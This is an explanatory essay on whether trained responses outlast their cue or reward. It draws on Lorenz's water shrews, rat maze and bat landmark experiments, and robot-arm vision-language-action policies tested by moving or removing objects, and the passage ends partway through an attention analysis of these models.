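# Lorenz's water shrews and learned AI policies: testing whether a trained response outlasts its cue or its reward

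## What Lorenz saw his water shrews do

An animal that has practised a movement many times in one place may keep making it after the object that prompted it is gone or the movement stops bringing food. Psychologists and zoologists have studied this for more than a century, mostly by removing the object or the food and watching what the animal does next. Many AI systems also learn their behaviour through training, so the same tests apply to them. For example, an experiment could test whether a robot arm that has learned to pick up a cup still reaches for the cup's usual spot when the cup is gone.

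One of the best-known animal cases comes from Konrad Lorenz (1903–1989), an Austrian zoologist who helped to found ethology, the comparative study of animal behaviour, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. Lorenz kept water shrews (*Neomys fodiens*), insect-eating mammals hardly bigger than a man's thumb that dive for much of their prey. He wrote about them in a popular book published in Vienna in 1949 and in English in 1952. People tend to retell the story in one line that is slightly wrong in nearly every part: Lorenz took away a stone, and his shrews went on jumping over it.

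### The tank and the runway

*King Solomon's Ring* (Lorenz, 1952) describes how Lorenz raised eight water shrews from a single litter, taken while still blind from a nest beside the Neusiedlersee, a lake on the border of Austria and Hungary. He later moved them to a glass tank a little over a yard long and about two feet wide, with a small table at each end. The water was level with the tabletops, so the shrews had two islands with open water between them. Their nest-box stood on one island. On the other, Lorenz had placed two stones close against the glass to keep the table from floating. The shrews liked to run along the wall, and the stones lay in their way, so they jumped on and off them.

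On unfamiliar ground, a water shrew felt its way step by step, sweeping its whiskers right and left, along a crooked course shaped by many small accidents. After a few repetitions, it began to recognise stretches of the route. When it reached one, it dashed forward a short way, repeating each step and turn of the previous trip, then slowed down to feel its way again. With practice, the dashes grew longer and more numerous until they merged and the shrew ran the whole course in a single rush. Lorenz called the result a path habit, a route that the animal learns movement by movement and then runs without feeling the way. Often there was still one spot where the shrew lost its bearings every time and had to stop and sniff. A shrew that strayed from its path by as little as an inch also had to stop and find its place.

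A quarter of a century later, in his ethology textbook *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, Lorenz (1978) described the same build-up in mice on a raised maze of wooden slats. The mice hesitated slightly where two separately learned stretches met. He also proposed a mechanism, taken from the zoologist Alfred Kühn. Each movement brings the animal into a new situation, which both confirms that it is still on course and triggers the next movement, so the remembered sequence of movements has to stay synchronized with the incoming sequence of sensations. Critics had objected that on this account a single misplaced step should leave an animal completely lost, and Lorenz replied that this does happen to water shrews.

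### Two leaps at nothing

Lorenz moved both stones out of the runway and put them together in the middle of the table. The shrews ran along the wall and jumped where a stone had been. They landed with a bump and felt around with their whiskers as if in a strange place. They then felt their way back until they recognised the ground, turned round, rushed along the same stretch, and jumped and fell again. They explored the place where the stone had lain only after this second fall. Lorenz compares them to a small boy who gets stuck while reciting a poem and starts again from an earlier verse.

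The stones never left the tank, and the shrews had been using them as steps rather than jumping over them. The "over" in the popular version may come from Lorenz himself, who remarks a few lines later that a rat would not dream of jumping over a missing stone. Most importantly, the shrews persisted only briefly. After the leap failed twice, they investigated. Unfortunately, Lorenz does not record what they did on the next run or the next morning. If the leap had returned after a night's rest, that would point to a much deeper habit than if two failures had ended it for good.

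The episode has lost more detail in retelling. In a lecture on animal behaviour published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer tells it at the same point in Lorenz's scheme of learning, but the animal is now a pet vole, a rodent, which leaps onto an obstacle on its way back to the nest. When someone takes the obstacle away, the vole leaps anyway and drops to the ground. The anecdote leaves out the return to known ground, the second try and the exploration. The lecturer adds that such habits can be pretty resistant to change. That is a fair summary of what Lorenz believed, but the leap at the missing stone is weak evidence for it.

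Lorenz had better evidence in two other habits. When the young shrews first explored their table, they kept dashing back to the nest-box. Instead of running in at the door, they jumped onto the roof, felt along its edge for the opening and swung in with a half somersault. They soon learned exactly where the door was and no longer had to feel for it, but they kept jumping onto the roof first for as long as they lived. Four of the eight died after a fight, and the other four lived for nearly seven months. The shrews also kept following needless loops in their paths. A loop took weeks to become a little shorter, and after months the path was still far from straight.

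Unlike the leap at the missing stone, these habits always worked, though Lorenz does not dwell on the difference. Jumping onto the roof got the shrew into the box, and running the loop got it to the end of the path, even if both wasted effort. The leap at the stone failed with a jolt, and after two attempts the shrew began to explore. On Lorenz's evidence, then, his shrews kept merely inefficient habits for months but within moments began to question one that hurt. One tank of shrews cannot establish this as a rule.

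### Did the shrews ignore the gap or never check for it?

Lorenz took the episode to show "the preponderance of motor habit over present perception". He wrote that one might say the animal "actually disbelieves its senses" when they detect a change that calls for different movements. He argued that a water shrew in a new environment could see a stone of that size perfectly well and would avoid it or climb it sensibly, but that the habit, once set, overrode this ability.

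Yet on the next page he calls the same animal nearly blind, and says this is why it benefits from path habits, which let it run very fast without spending any time on orientation. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, and they suggest different explanations of the leap. Perhaps the shrew sensed the empty space but jumped out of habit anyway. Or perhaps a shrew at full speed takes in very little about the ground ahead, in which case it had no sensory evidence to disbelieve. It has to jump before it reaches the landing place, and its whiskers cannot touch a stone that is not there. The textbook gives some support to the second explanation, since Lorenz says there that a practised route aids survival by freeing the animal from reaction times. The observation alone cannot decide between them, because Lorenz had no means of showing whether the running shrew had detected the gap before it jumped.

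Lorenz recognized that the arrangement has a drawback. Someone had reported, "quite plausibly" in his view, that water shrews had broken their necks by jumping into a recently drained pond. The report fits his account, but it is hearsay, because he gives no name, place or number.

The tank observation is limited because it comes from one keeper and one litter. Lorenz does not state how many of the shrews leapt, how many times he moved the stones, or how long the animals had been using the runway. He ran no comparison, such as with shrews that had not yet learned the path, or with stones lifted and put back in the same place to test the effect of the disturbance alone. When he wrote about the episode again in 1978, he said he had been able to demonstrate the effect but added no figures. His claim that rats are more adaptable is also only an assertion, and experiments with rats in altered mazes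 do not support it very well.

### The same species in a maze

Köhler (1996) later ran a controlled test with water shrews, described in *Umwegversuche mit tauchenden Wasserspitzmäusen (Neomys fodiens)*. Eight adults learned to dive through a small tank, around four movable plastic barriers, to a piece of mealworm at the far end. Hitting a barrier or swimming all the way into a dead end counted as one error, and swimming partway into a dead end counted as half an error. Once a shrew reached the food without an error, it faced a different arrangement the next day. Each animal worked through eleven arrangements and needed, on average, between about 41 and 77 trials to master one.

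Two of the results bear directly on Lorenz. When Köhler removed all the barriers, the shrews at first still partly followed the old winding course to the food, but on the way back they swam straight at once. This is about as clean a removal as anyone has tried on this species, though Köhler gives it only two sentences and no counts. The other result concerns barriers that appeared where the shrews had learned to expect open water. The first two barriers on the route accounted for more than half of all 1,695.5 errors, and Köhler attributes this mainly to their position in the path the shrews had learned earlier. When he shifted one barrier by only eight centimetres, the shrews still averaged 5.5 errors at it on the way out and 6.7 on the way back.

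The shrews still adjusted quickly. In trials six to ten, the error rate fell to between 16 and 50 percent of its level in the first five trials, depending on the arrangement. Individuals differed a great deal, with total errors on their first days in the various mazes ranging from 93 to 318.5. Köhler concludes that water shrews tend to keep to a learned course when heading for a fixed goal, but that they can adapt quickly to new conditions and are more flexible than Lorenz had inferred.

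That seems right, but Köhler's shrews had only a few days with each route before it changed, and by the later mazes they had plenty of experience with barriers that move. Lorenz's animals lived with one runway, probably for much longer. The maze results count against his verdict that no animal is so much a slave to its habits, but they are consistent with what he saw in the tank, where the old habit also persisted briefly before the shrews adjusted.

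Köhler also replaced an opaque barrier in the maze with a glass pane of the same size. The diving shrews swam the maze as before, so they were evidently steering by touch and by the feel of their own movements. Shrews swimming at the surface looked for a short cut and bumped into the glass. The same animal may rely on its eyes in one situation and hardly at all in another, so both of Lorenz's remarks about its sight could be true of different situations.

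### Learned persistence and innate persistence

Lorenz is better known for describing another kind of behaviour that continues without its object. A greylag goose that notices an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back in. If someone removes the egg halfway, she will often complete the movement with nothing under her bill. Lorenz also described what he called vacuum activity, in which an animal performs an inherited movement with nothing there to trigger it, as when a well-fed captive starling makes the movements of catching flies in a room without flies.

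These movements are innate to the species. A goose does not learn egg-rolling through practice and reward, and it does not lose the movement when reward is taken away. An example in Lorenz's textbook shows how little such a movement may depend on circumstances. Starlings find food by pushing the closed bill into a crack and forcing it open. Waltraud Neweklovsky counted these prying movements in captive birds and found that starlings with open dishes of food and no cracks pried hardly less often than starlings that had to pry for every meal. The drive to pry is internal, and neither hunger nor the surroundings change it much.

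Unlike the goose's behavior, the shrews' leap came from practice. Jumping itself may be innate, but no shrew is born jumping at that point along that pane of glass. This makes the leap a better starting point than the goose for thinking about trained machines, because it has a training history that a tester can lengthen, shorten or change.

But Lorenz thought that a thoroughly practised movement comes to resemble an inherited one. It resists change. His teacher Karl Bühler used to say that all learning can be undone. Lorenz agreed about learning through reward, which counter-training can extinguish, but had reservations about practised movement. He suspected that a well-drilled movement never disappears completely and that later learning covers it without erasing it. His evidence came from sports coaches, whose self-taught swimmers and tennis players could never shed their bad form. An animal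 can also come to want to perform a practised movement for its own sake. Lorenz could cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose macaques kept repeating a learned task without further reward. If both suspicions are correct, a skilled movement might outlast its reward for reasons other than a failure to notice that the reward has stopped.

### Policies, and what a tester can take away from them

In machine learning, a policy might persist in this way. A policy is the rule, usually implemented as a neural network, that a trained system uses to turn what it observes into actions or words. Textbooks write it as π(a | o), the probability that the system takes action *a* when it observes *o*. The observation may be a camera image, a video game screen or a typed question. The network stores the rule in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. An action or sequence that the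 policy produces in nearly the same form each time is a stereotyped response, as the shrews' leap was.

Engineers train policies in two main ways, and often combine them. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did, such as points in a game or a person's rating of an answer. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high total reward more probable. In learning from demonstrations, people perform the task themselves, for example by steering a robot arm by remote control, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network reproduces what the person did in each situation. This method uses no reward, so a policy trained only on demonstrations never had one that could be withdrawn.

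Most AI systems in everyday use run with frozen weights, meaning that their developers have stopped adjusting them. A frozen policy still responds to what it observes, including its own recent failures if these remain in view, but those failures don't change its weights. A shrew's learning can't be switched off in this way, so Lorenz's animals could already have learned from one hard landing by the time they made their second leap.

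It helps to say exactly what a tester removes, because people use words like "habit" and "persistence" for the results of quite different experiments.

Lorenz took away the cue, meaning the object, input or instruction that was present when the animal or machine learned the response. In a removal test, the tester takes away or moves the cue after training and records whether the response still occurs. Strictly, only each shrew's first leap counts as a removal test, because the second followed a fall. Lorenz also came to believe that each stretch of a path triggers the next movement. If he was right, the run-up along the wall triggered the leap, and he had removed only the landing place. A shrew that jumps under those conditions is responding to a cue that is still present. The same confusion can arise whenever a tester deletes the obvious object from a scene and leaves the rest intact.

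A tester can also leave the cue in place and make the reward less desirable, which is called a devaluation test. For example, after a rat has learned to press a lever for a particular food, the experimenter lets it eat its fill of that food, or makes the food sickening, and then offers the lever again without delivering anything. If the rat presses less from the first moments, it was acting with the outcome in mind, whereas if it presses as before, the cue alone was driving it. The experimenter has to measure the response before any new learning takes place. Neither Lorenz nor Köhler ran this test on water shrews. Köhler came closest when he wondered whether a full stomach changed how vigorously his animals swam to the food, but he could not settle the question with his set-up. Water shrews are also awkward subjects for the test because they can starve within a few hours.

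The third procedure stops the reward while the learner keeps practising, and leaves the cue and the value of the outcome unchanged. The usual result is extinction, the decline of a learned response when the learner repeats it without reward. Persistence is measured by how long the decline takes. An animal needs no special arrangement for this test because it learns all the time. But reward affects a machine's policy only by changing its weights, so if the weights are frozen, removing the reward doesn't change how the policy responds. To test whether a machine's response outlasts its reward, the tester has to restart training.

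## What a sound removal test needs: rats and bats

Some forty years before Lorenz published his story, the American psychologist John B. Watson, who later founded behaviourism, predicted that a trained rat would behave much as the shrews did. He wanted to know which senses a white rat uses to run a maze. In *Kinesthetic and Organic Sensations*, Watson (1907) ran some trained rats in the dark and removed the eyes, the whiskers or the olfactory bulbs (the part of the brain that receives smells) of others. Almost all of them still ran or learned the maze about as well as intact rats. One young male that had lost his eyes, whiskers and sense of smell learned more slowly than usual but ended up running the maze in ten to fourteen seconds, no slower than an intact rat.

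Watson concluded that the rats steered by kinaesthesis, the feel of their own movements. He imagined a running rat thinking, "I have gone so far, I ought to be turning about now!" He predicted that a trained rat would therefore try to turn at the usual distance even when there was no longer an opening there. He could not change the length of his alleys, so he left the test for later.

The young male also shows that a practised route can include a needless detour. He repeatedly dashed a full body length past one correct turning, then went back and took it. He kept doing this long after he had stopped making his other errors, until the experimenter happened to cough as he reached the turning and startled him into taking it properly. Like the shrews' needless loops, the detour still got him to the food.

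### Rats that ran into walls

For the test a year later, reported in *Orientation in the White Rat*, Carr and Watson (1908) built a wooden maze that they could saw into three parts. Taking out the middle part shortened four of the alleys but left every turn in the same order and direction. Seven rats took part, six sighted and one blind. After sawing the maze, Carr and Watson put it back together and let the rats run it four times a day for another week before removing the middle part, so that the cuts and their smell would no longer disturb the animals.

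The rats ran into the end walls. One female, whose record Carr and Watson considered typical, hit the first wall "with all her strength", staggered, and did not run normally again for nine feet. Her fourth run was perfect. The next day she hit the same wall so hard that her whole body landed against it. She had another perfect run by the end of that day, and on the third day she slowed down and sniffed at the changed corners before turning. On average, the rats needed sixteen runs to adjust fully, about as many as rats often need to learn a new, equally complex maze.

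In this rat, the old movement came back at nearly full strength after a night's rest, even though her last run the day before had no errors. Lorenz left no such next-day record for his shrews.

Carr and Watson then kept the rats on the short maze for three weeks and put the middle part back. The place where the rats had learned to turn was now solid wall in one alley and the mouth of a blind alley in three others. All the rats tried to turn through the wall, struck it at an angle and slid along it for eight to ten inches. They all ran into the three blind alleys too, often at full speed to the end. The disturbance lasted about twelve runs over three days. It had largely gone by the end of the first day but was prominent again at the start of the second and third. After a rat had learned to run straight past the old turning point, it still swerved an inch or two towards it.

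These results are hard to reconcile with Lorenz's remark that a rat would never jump over a missing stone. A rat that turns and hits a solid wall where there used to be an opening is making the same mistake as the shrew. After failing to find the opening, Carr and Watson's rats often recovered as the shrews had, by going back to an earlier stretch of the maze and trying again from there.

In Lorenz's defence, these rats had weeks of drill in alleys six inches wide, with very little to look at, and he may have been thinking of rats on open ground. The sighted rats also touched the wall only twice and hesitated three times in 120 runs at one of the shortened corners, while the blind rat ran into it as he did everywhere else. Sight alone does not seem to explain this, because the same six sighted rats kept running into similar walls at other corners, and Carr and Watson admitted that they could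 not account for the difference. So Lorenz was wrong about rats in general. He might still be right that a rat gives up sooner than a shrew, but testing that would require training both on the same runway.

### Movements or places?

Watson's own results had already cast doubt on the idea that rats steer only by the feel of their movements. He took nine rats that knew the maze well (three blind, two without smell, two partly deaf and two intact) and turned the whole maze halfway round. The layout inside was unchanged, so the run should have felt the same. Yet one of the intact rats, which normally took about 16 seconds, entered every blind alley and took well over two minutes. The first half-turn did not affect the blind rats, but they too became confused when Watson later turned the maze to face east. Moving the maze eight feet across the room without turning it disturbed none of the rats.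 The rats evidently sensed direction somehow, but Watson could not explain how.

Harvey Carr followed this up with nearly two hundred rats. In *Maze Studies with the White Rat* (1917), he found that the light in the room made a large difference. When he rotated the maze, four rats averaged 7.15 errors in a well-lit room, 1.90 in a darkened room, and 3.20 when he lit the room again, although by then they had more experience of rotation. After a rotation, rats also made twice as many errors on a maze without side walls, which gave them a better view of the room, as on an ordinary maze. At least part of the disturbance therefore came from what the rats could see outside the maze.

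Walter Hunter, another American psychologist, challenged the movement theory in a different way in 1929. *Double Alternation Spatial Maze*, by the maze supplier ConductScience, describes his maze, in which all the distances between turns were equal and every turn was a right angle. One right turn felt like any other, so a rat needed more than the feel of its last few steps to know which one it had reached.

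In the 1940s Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, argued that rats learn where things are and build up something like a map. The standard test of this uses a maze shaped like a cross. The experimenter trains a rat to start from the south arm and turn right to find food in the east arm, then starts it from the north. The rat will turn right again and go west if it has learned a movement, or turn left and go east if it has learned a place. Different laboratories obtained both results. Rats tended to go to the place when the room offered plenty of landmarks and to repeat the turn when it did not. Longer training also favored the turn. Mark Packard and James McGaugh reported in 1996 that most of their rats went to the place after about a week of training, but most made the old turn after another week.

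The two theories are also less opposed than they once seemed. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* describes mice that learned to reach one food site from their home cage and later a second one, tracking their position by the feel of their own movements. In a trial without food, they travelled directly from one site to the other, a route they had not been trained on. So the sense that Watson thought drove a fixed chain of turns can also help an animal work out a new path.

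The result of a removal test therefore depends on how much training came before it. The same rat might look flexible after a week of training and habit-bound after two, so a report that leaves out the amount of training is hard to interpret.

### Moving a landmark and taking it away

Bats make good subjects because they fly fast along learned routes and because a microphone can record the echolocation calls they use to sense the way ahead. In 1958, the zoologist Donald Griffin described a bat that had learned an S-shaped flight between its roost and a feeding place. When Griffin moved a large board so that the gap beside it was on the opposite side, the bat flew into the board where the gap had been. It was making about twenty calls a second at the time.

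*Echolocating bats can use acoustic landmarks for spatial orientation* (Jensen and colleagues, 2005) recounts Griffin's experiment and reports a much better controlled one. The experimenters hung a fine net across a room too dark for the bats to see in and cut a hole in it 35 centimetres wide, with a mealworm on the far side. A camera tripod stood ten centimetres to the left of the hole. They kept moving the hole and the tripod together, so the hole's position in the room was of little use to the bats, but its position next to the tripod never changed. Nine big brown bats began the training and three completed it. With the tripod in place, those three found the hole in at least 99 percent of trials and hit the net only about once every three trials.

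Once in each session, Jensen and colleagues moved the tripod and left the hole in the net where it was. The bats flew at the unbroken net beside the tripod. One bat never found the hole in these trials, and the other two found it in a fifth of them. The bats averaged between 1.8 and 3 crashes per trial, and they might have crashed more, because the experimenters ended a trial after the third crash.

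The experimenters also ran sessions without the tripod, using the two surviving bats. The bats averaged 1.4 and 2.2 crashes per trial but got through the hole more than four times out of five. About half of their crashes were where the hole had been in the previous session, and by the fifth or sixth trial of the day they rarely flew there. The experimenters also moved the hole at the start of each session, so these sessions did not test the tripod's removal alone.

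If Jensen and colleagues had only removed the tripod and never moved it, they would have seen bats searching longer and crashing more. That could mean that the bats had lost their landmark, or merely that a change in the room had unsettled them. Moving the tripod separates these explanations because it gives the bat two places to go. A bat that heads for the old position is relying on a remembered place or route, while one that heads for the net beside the moved tripod is following the tripod. If the bat does neither, the change has probably disrupted its behaviour altogether. Removing a cue gives the response no new position to move to, so a tester can see only whether it continues at the old one. Removal can still show what an animal falls back on when its usual guide is gone. These bats fell back on the hole's last known position.

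Lorenz moved his stones to a spot where a shrew running along the glass would not meet them, so for the shrew this was the same as removing them.

Egyptian fruit bats gave the opposite result. *Sensory systems and spatial memory in the fruit bat Rousettus aegyptiacus* reports that once they had learned where a perch was, moving the landmarks around it made no difference to them, in light or in darkness. The two studies differed in what the bats had to learn as well as in species. A bat that can find a perch by its place in the room doesn't need the landmarks beside it, whereas the big brown bats had little else to go by.

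Lorenz left open whether his shrews ignored the gap or never checked for it, and fruit bats also offer the best evidence so far on that question. These bats aim the sonar clicks they make with their tongues, so a microphone array can show where a bat is directing its sonar. Finger, Eveland and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing in Egyptian fruit bats*, trained bats to land on a perch in a fixed position and occasionally moved it by 15 or 30 centimetres, roughly one or two body lengths. In the light, the bats landed successfully after the smaller move but often failed after the larger one. In the dark, they often failed even after the smaller move. When they failed, they had been aiming their clicks at the perch's old position.

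That looks like a failure to check, because the bats could echolocate but pointed their sonar at the wrong spot. However, a bat flying towards the old position may point its clicks there simply because it is going that way, and only three bats completed the tests. Still, where a bat points its sonar is much better evidence of whether it checked than the fact that it missed.

### The steps of the test

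Taken together, these experiments suggest a procedure that would work for a rat, a bat or a trained machine.

1. Show that the response depends on the cue before removing anything. If an object stands in the same place throughout training, nobody can tell afterwards whether the subject learned the object or the place. Jensen and colleagues avoided this by moving the hole and the tripod together, at first every fourth trial and later after every trial. With a perch that never moves, a fruit bat's indifference to the landmarks is no sign of a stubborn habit, because it may never have been using them.

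2. Change only the cue. Carr found that trained rats react to things that hardly anyone would think of as part of the task. When he washed the maze, eight rats out of ten were disturbed. When the experimenter stood on the other side of it, the average rose from 0.11 errors to 2.50, and all the errors were close to the experimenter and in his direction. On the other hand, whirling twelve rats round until they were dizzy caused no errors at all once they had recovered enough to run. Since intuition is such a poor guide here, the tester should include sham trials, with the same handling, noise and delay but with the cue back where it was. Jensen and colleagues took a similar precaution. When they moved only the tripod, they still caught the bat, waited as long as usual and made the sounds of moving the net.

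3. Check that the subject can detect the change. The echo from the tripod was more than 20 decibels stronger than the echo from the net, so the bats may not have noticed the net in time. One of them sometimes stopped short in front of it, as if it had picked up the faint echo, and then flew into it on the next attempt. The calls before a crash looked no different from the calls before a clean pass, and Jensen and colleagues could not decide whether the bats had missed the net or ignored it. One remedy is a separate test with no practised response to get in the way. *Tree shrews (Tupaia belangeri) exhibit novelty preference in the novel location memory task* describes five animals (not true shrews, despite the name) that grew used to three objects over three days. When the experimenters moved one of the objects, the animals explored more, though they did not single out the one that had moved.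 They had noticed that something was different, which is the minimum a removal test requires.

4. Measure how often the response occurs where the cue never was. Carr and Watson's rats kept running into three particular blind alleys and hardly ever entered the others. The other alleys supply the baseline, and they show that the rats were repeating a learned turn at a learned distance. Without such a comparison, a restless animal that tries every gap would look extremely persistent.

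5. Count trials until the response stops, then test again on another day. The rats' collisions returned overnight, so a tester who had gone home after the first perfect run would have recorded a much weaker habit than the rats really had. Repeated changes bring a difficulty of their own, because the subject learns to expect them. After five rounds of rotation, Carr could turn his maze between four positions without disturbing the rats at all, although four new positions in between confused them again. Finger and colleagues therefore moved the perch only once a day, among six to eight ordinary trials, and never on the first or last.

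The last step is easier with a machine. An animal has only one first trial after a change, but a tester can reset a policy with frozen weights to the same starting state and run that trial hundreds of times.

### A persistence ratio

To compare subjects, it helps to have one number for how much of the response survives. Let the rate be the share of trials in which the subject makes the response at a given place. The persistence ratio is then:

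persistence ratio = (rate after removal − baseline) ÷ (rate with cue − baseline)

A ratio of 1 means the subject makes the response as often without the cue as with it. A ratio of 0 means the response has fallen to its level in places where the cue never was. The ratio can be negative if the subject now avoids the spot.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot arm has learned to pick up a cup. With the cup in its usual place, the arm reaches there in 18 of 20 trials, a rate of 0.90. After the tester removes the cup, the arm reaches for the empty spot in 12 of 20 trials, or 0.60. It reaches for a comparable spot that never held a cup in 2 of 20, or 0.10. The ratio is (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.625, so a little under two-thirds of the cup's effect on the arm remains after the cup is removed.

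A second invented arm sweeps over the whole table whenever it can't find a cup. It also scores 0.90 with the cup and 0.60 without it, but it reaches for the comparison spot in 0.60 of trials too, so its ratio is 0. The two arms reach for the empty spot equally often, and only the baseline shows that the second one doesn't favor it.

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate. Twelve reaches out of twenty are compatible with a true rate from about 0.39 to 0.78, which would put the first arm's ratio between roughly 0.36 and 0.85 even if the other two rates were exact. The ratio also becomes useless when the rate with the cue is barely above the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero. That is another reason to begin by showing that the cue matters.

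When subjects keep learning, the ratio needs a separate value for each trial or small block of trials. Carr and Watson did not publish the counts needed for an exact figure, but their rats would have scored close to 1 on the first run through the lengthened maze and close to 0 after about twelve runs. An average over all those runs would hide both the collisions and the recovery.

If the tester moves the cue instead of deleting it, the same formula applies separately to the old and new places. Suppose the cup moves to the other side of the table, and the first invented arm then reaches for the old spot in 0.20 of trials and the new one in 0.80. With the same baseline, the ratios are 0.125 and 0.875, so the arm is mostly following the cup. If the two figures were swapped, it would mostly be reaching for a spot on the table.

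## Moving or removing the object: robot arms

The robot arm and cup in the last section were hypothetical, but since 2025 several research groups have run the same kind of test on real policies. They move or remove the object that an arm has learned to pick up, then record where the hand goes. These are the closest machine experiments to what Lorenz did with his stones.

The policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket", and output arm movements.

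### From demonstration to movement

Engineers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from a huge collection of images and text and can find a named object in a picture. They then train it on recordings of a person steering the arm. The training software splits each recording into single moments. Each moment supplies one example, made up of the camera images *o*, the position of the arm *q*, the instruction *l* and the short run of movements τ that the person made next. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, state the aim of the training in one line:

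maximise the average of log π(τ | o, q, l) over all examples

In words, the network should make the person's movements as probable as possible, given the images, the arm's position and the instruction.

This formula does not reward the network for finding the butter. If the butter stood in the same place in every demonstration, a network that locates it in the image will output the same movements as one that has stored its usual place, and score equally well. The usual place is then a shortcut, a feature that predicted the right action in training but is not what the task is about. Roboticists use the term grounding for locating the thing an instruction names in the current input and acting on that. A tester can distinguish grounding from the shortcut only by moving the butter.

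Most VLAs output the whole run of movements τ at once, as an action chunk, and the arm completes it before the policy takes in new images. Many engineers have the arm perform only the first part of each chunk before the policy takes in new images and replans. π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs ten movements at a time in most of the experiments below, and the arm performs five of them. SmolVLA, a smaller model, outputs fifty, and by default the arm performs them all. If someone moved the butter during those fifty movements, the arm would complete them unchanged.

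A chunk is a little like the short dashes that Lorenz's shrews made between stops to feel their way. But the shrews' dashes grew longer with practice, whereas an engineer fixes the length of a chunk. Chunks alone cannot explain the failures below, because an arm that replans every five movements observes the table dozens of times in a single trial.

### The missing salad dressing

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test scenes are its training scenes with the objects shifted too slightly for a person to notice. Leading models succeed in more than 90 percent of trials, but a policy that had memorised the objects' positions could do the same.

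Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the scenes. In one task the arm had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they deleted the bottle, the arm still reached for where it had stood and made a grasping motion. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. They also replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm made almost the same movements as before and fetched the dressing.

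The arm grasping at air is the closest parallel in this literature to a shrew leaping at a missing stone, and it has much the same weakness as evidence. It is a qualitative illustration, a few pictures of one task, with no count of how often the arm did this and no comparison with a spot where the bottle had never stood, so no persistence ratio can be calculated from it. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless took it as a sign of rote memorisation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from largely the same team, is more careful and says that such observations "do not by themselves establish memorization". Deleting the bottle also left the table, the basket, the other groceries and the instruction unchanged. Any of these might have been the real cue, just as the run along the glass may have been the real cue for the shrews.

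The position results are much firmer, because Zhou and colleagues counted successes over 50 trials per task. Two older VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once the object had moved more than about 0.2 units in the simulator. π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to roughly 0.4 units, but not beyond that. On one suite of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of trials, while the other two models succeeded in none.

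*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports a test that helps explain how an arm can perform a grasp without the object. When the experimenters withheld the camera images from a policy, basic reaching survived on the simpler LIBERO suites, where the layout is fixed and the arm's position and the task provide enough information. On long tasks, success fell as low as 31.8 percent. Withholding the instruction sharply reduced success on only one suite, where it fell to 8.8 percent. All the tasks in that suite share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. When an arm performs its usual task despite a nonsense instruction, the reason may therefore be just that the scene already identifies the task.

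Vo and colleagues measured what a real robot arm does when the requested object is absent. They trained four vision-language-action models on 2,000 demonstrations with eight groceries. Each demonstration had a single object on the table and an instruction that named it. Then they put out a different object from the one they asked for, for example the ketchup when the instruction named the mustard. The right response was to leave the object alone. In 100 trials per model, π0.5 did so at most about 40 percent of the time and the others 10 to 15 percent.

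These high rates of false grasping show something different from the salad dressing case, because here the arm picked up an object that was on the table. No demonstration had included a request that the operator refused, so the policies had no example of holding still. They had learned to grasp whenever an object was on the table, which was always correct in training.

### Recording where the hand first closes

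In the most informative study so far, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six VLAs on LIBERO tasks with groceries. They recorded where the gripper first closed, and counted a reach if it closed on the requested object.

This measure is more informative than task success, which requires the arm to find the object, grip it, carry it and release it in the right place. An arm that goes to the wrong place scores zero, and so does an arm that goes to the right place and drops the object. In one suite with rearranged scenes, SmolVLA closed first on the right bowl in 88.8 percent of trials, and in another it never reached the requested object, yet its success rate was zero in both. A success score also hides cases where the arm grabs the wrong object first and recovers later. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) similarly separates the skill from the choice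 of target by scoring whether the arm grasped anything, whether it ended within five centimetres of the named object, and whether it finished with that object in its grip.

In their first test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. For π0, the persistence ratio is about 0.985 if the baseline is the other position used in the demonstrations. π0.5 did somewhat better, closing at the old place in 121 of 200 trials and on the moved object in 42.

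This does not show what was sending the arms to the old place, because the surroundings looked nearly the same as in training and the instruction was identical. So Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite test, in which they kept a familiar scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They chose scenes where that object was not where it had stood in its own demonstrations. The hand could then go to the object, to the object's place in those demonstrations, or to the place where the arm normally worked in that scene.

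Almost no trial ended at the object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved the arm to where it always went in that scene in 100 of 100, 100 of 100 and 167 of 200 trials, respectively. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut, since the surroundings determine the movement and the instruction hardly matters. The three models from Physical Intelligence, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, moved the arm to where the newly requested object had stood in training in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 trials. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut, in which the object's name is the cue for a remembered place.

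A tester who varied only the instruction could easily have missed this. π0 sends the arm somewhere else when the request changes, so it appears to follow the instruction unless the tester also checks whether the object is there.

### Perception overridden in π0.5

When π0.5 went to the old place, it may have failed to locate the object, or it may have located the object and gone to the old place anyway. Lorenz could not tell which of these happened with his shrews, and even with bats the best available evidence was the direction of their sonar. A tester can look inside a neural network and also disable parts of it.

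A VLA divides the image into small patches and the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention weights determine how much information each token takes from each patch and each other token. Zhang and colleagues first measured how much attention the tokens for an object's name gave to each patch. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0 to 30 percent in π0.5. Over nine moved objects, π0.5's attention to the correct patches was 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0 it was only 0.8 times the average, so the object's name did not direct attention to the object.

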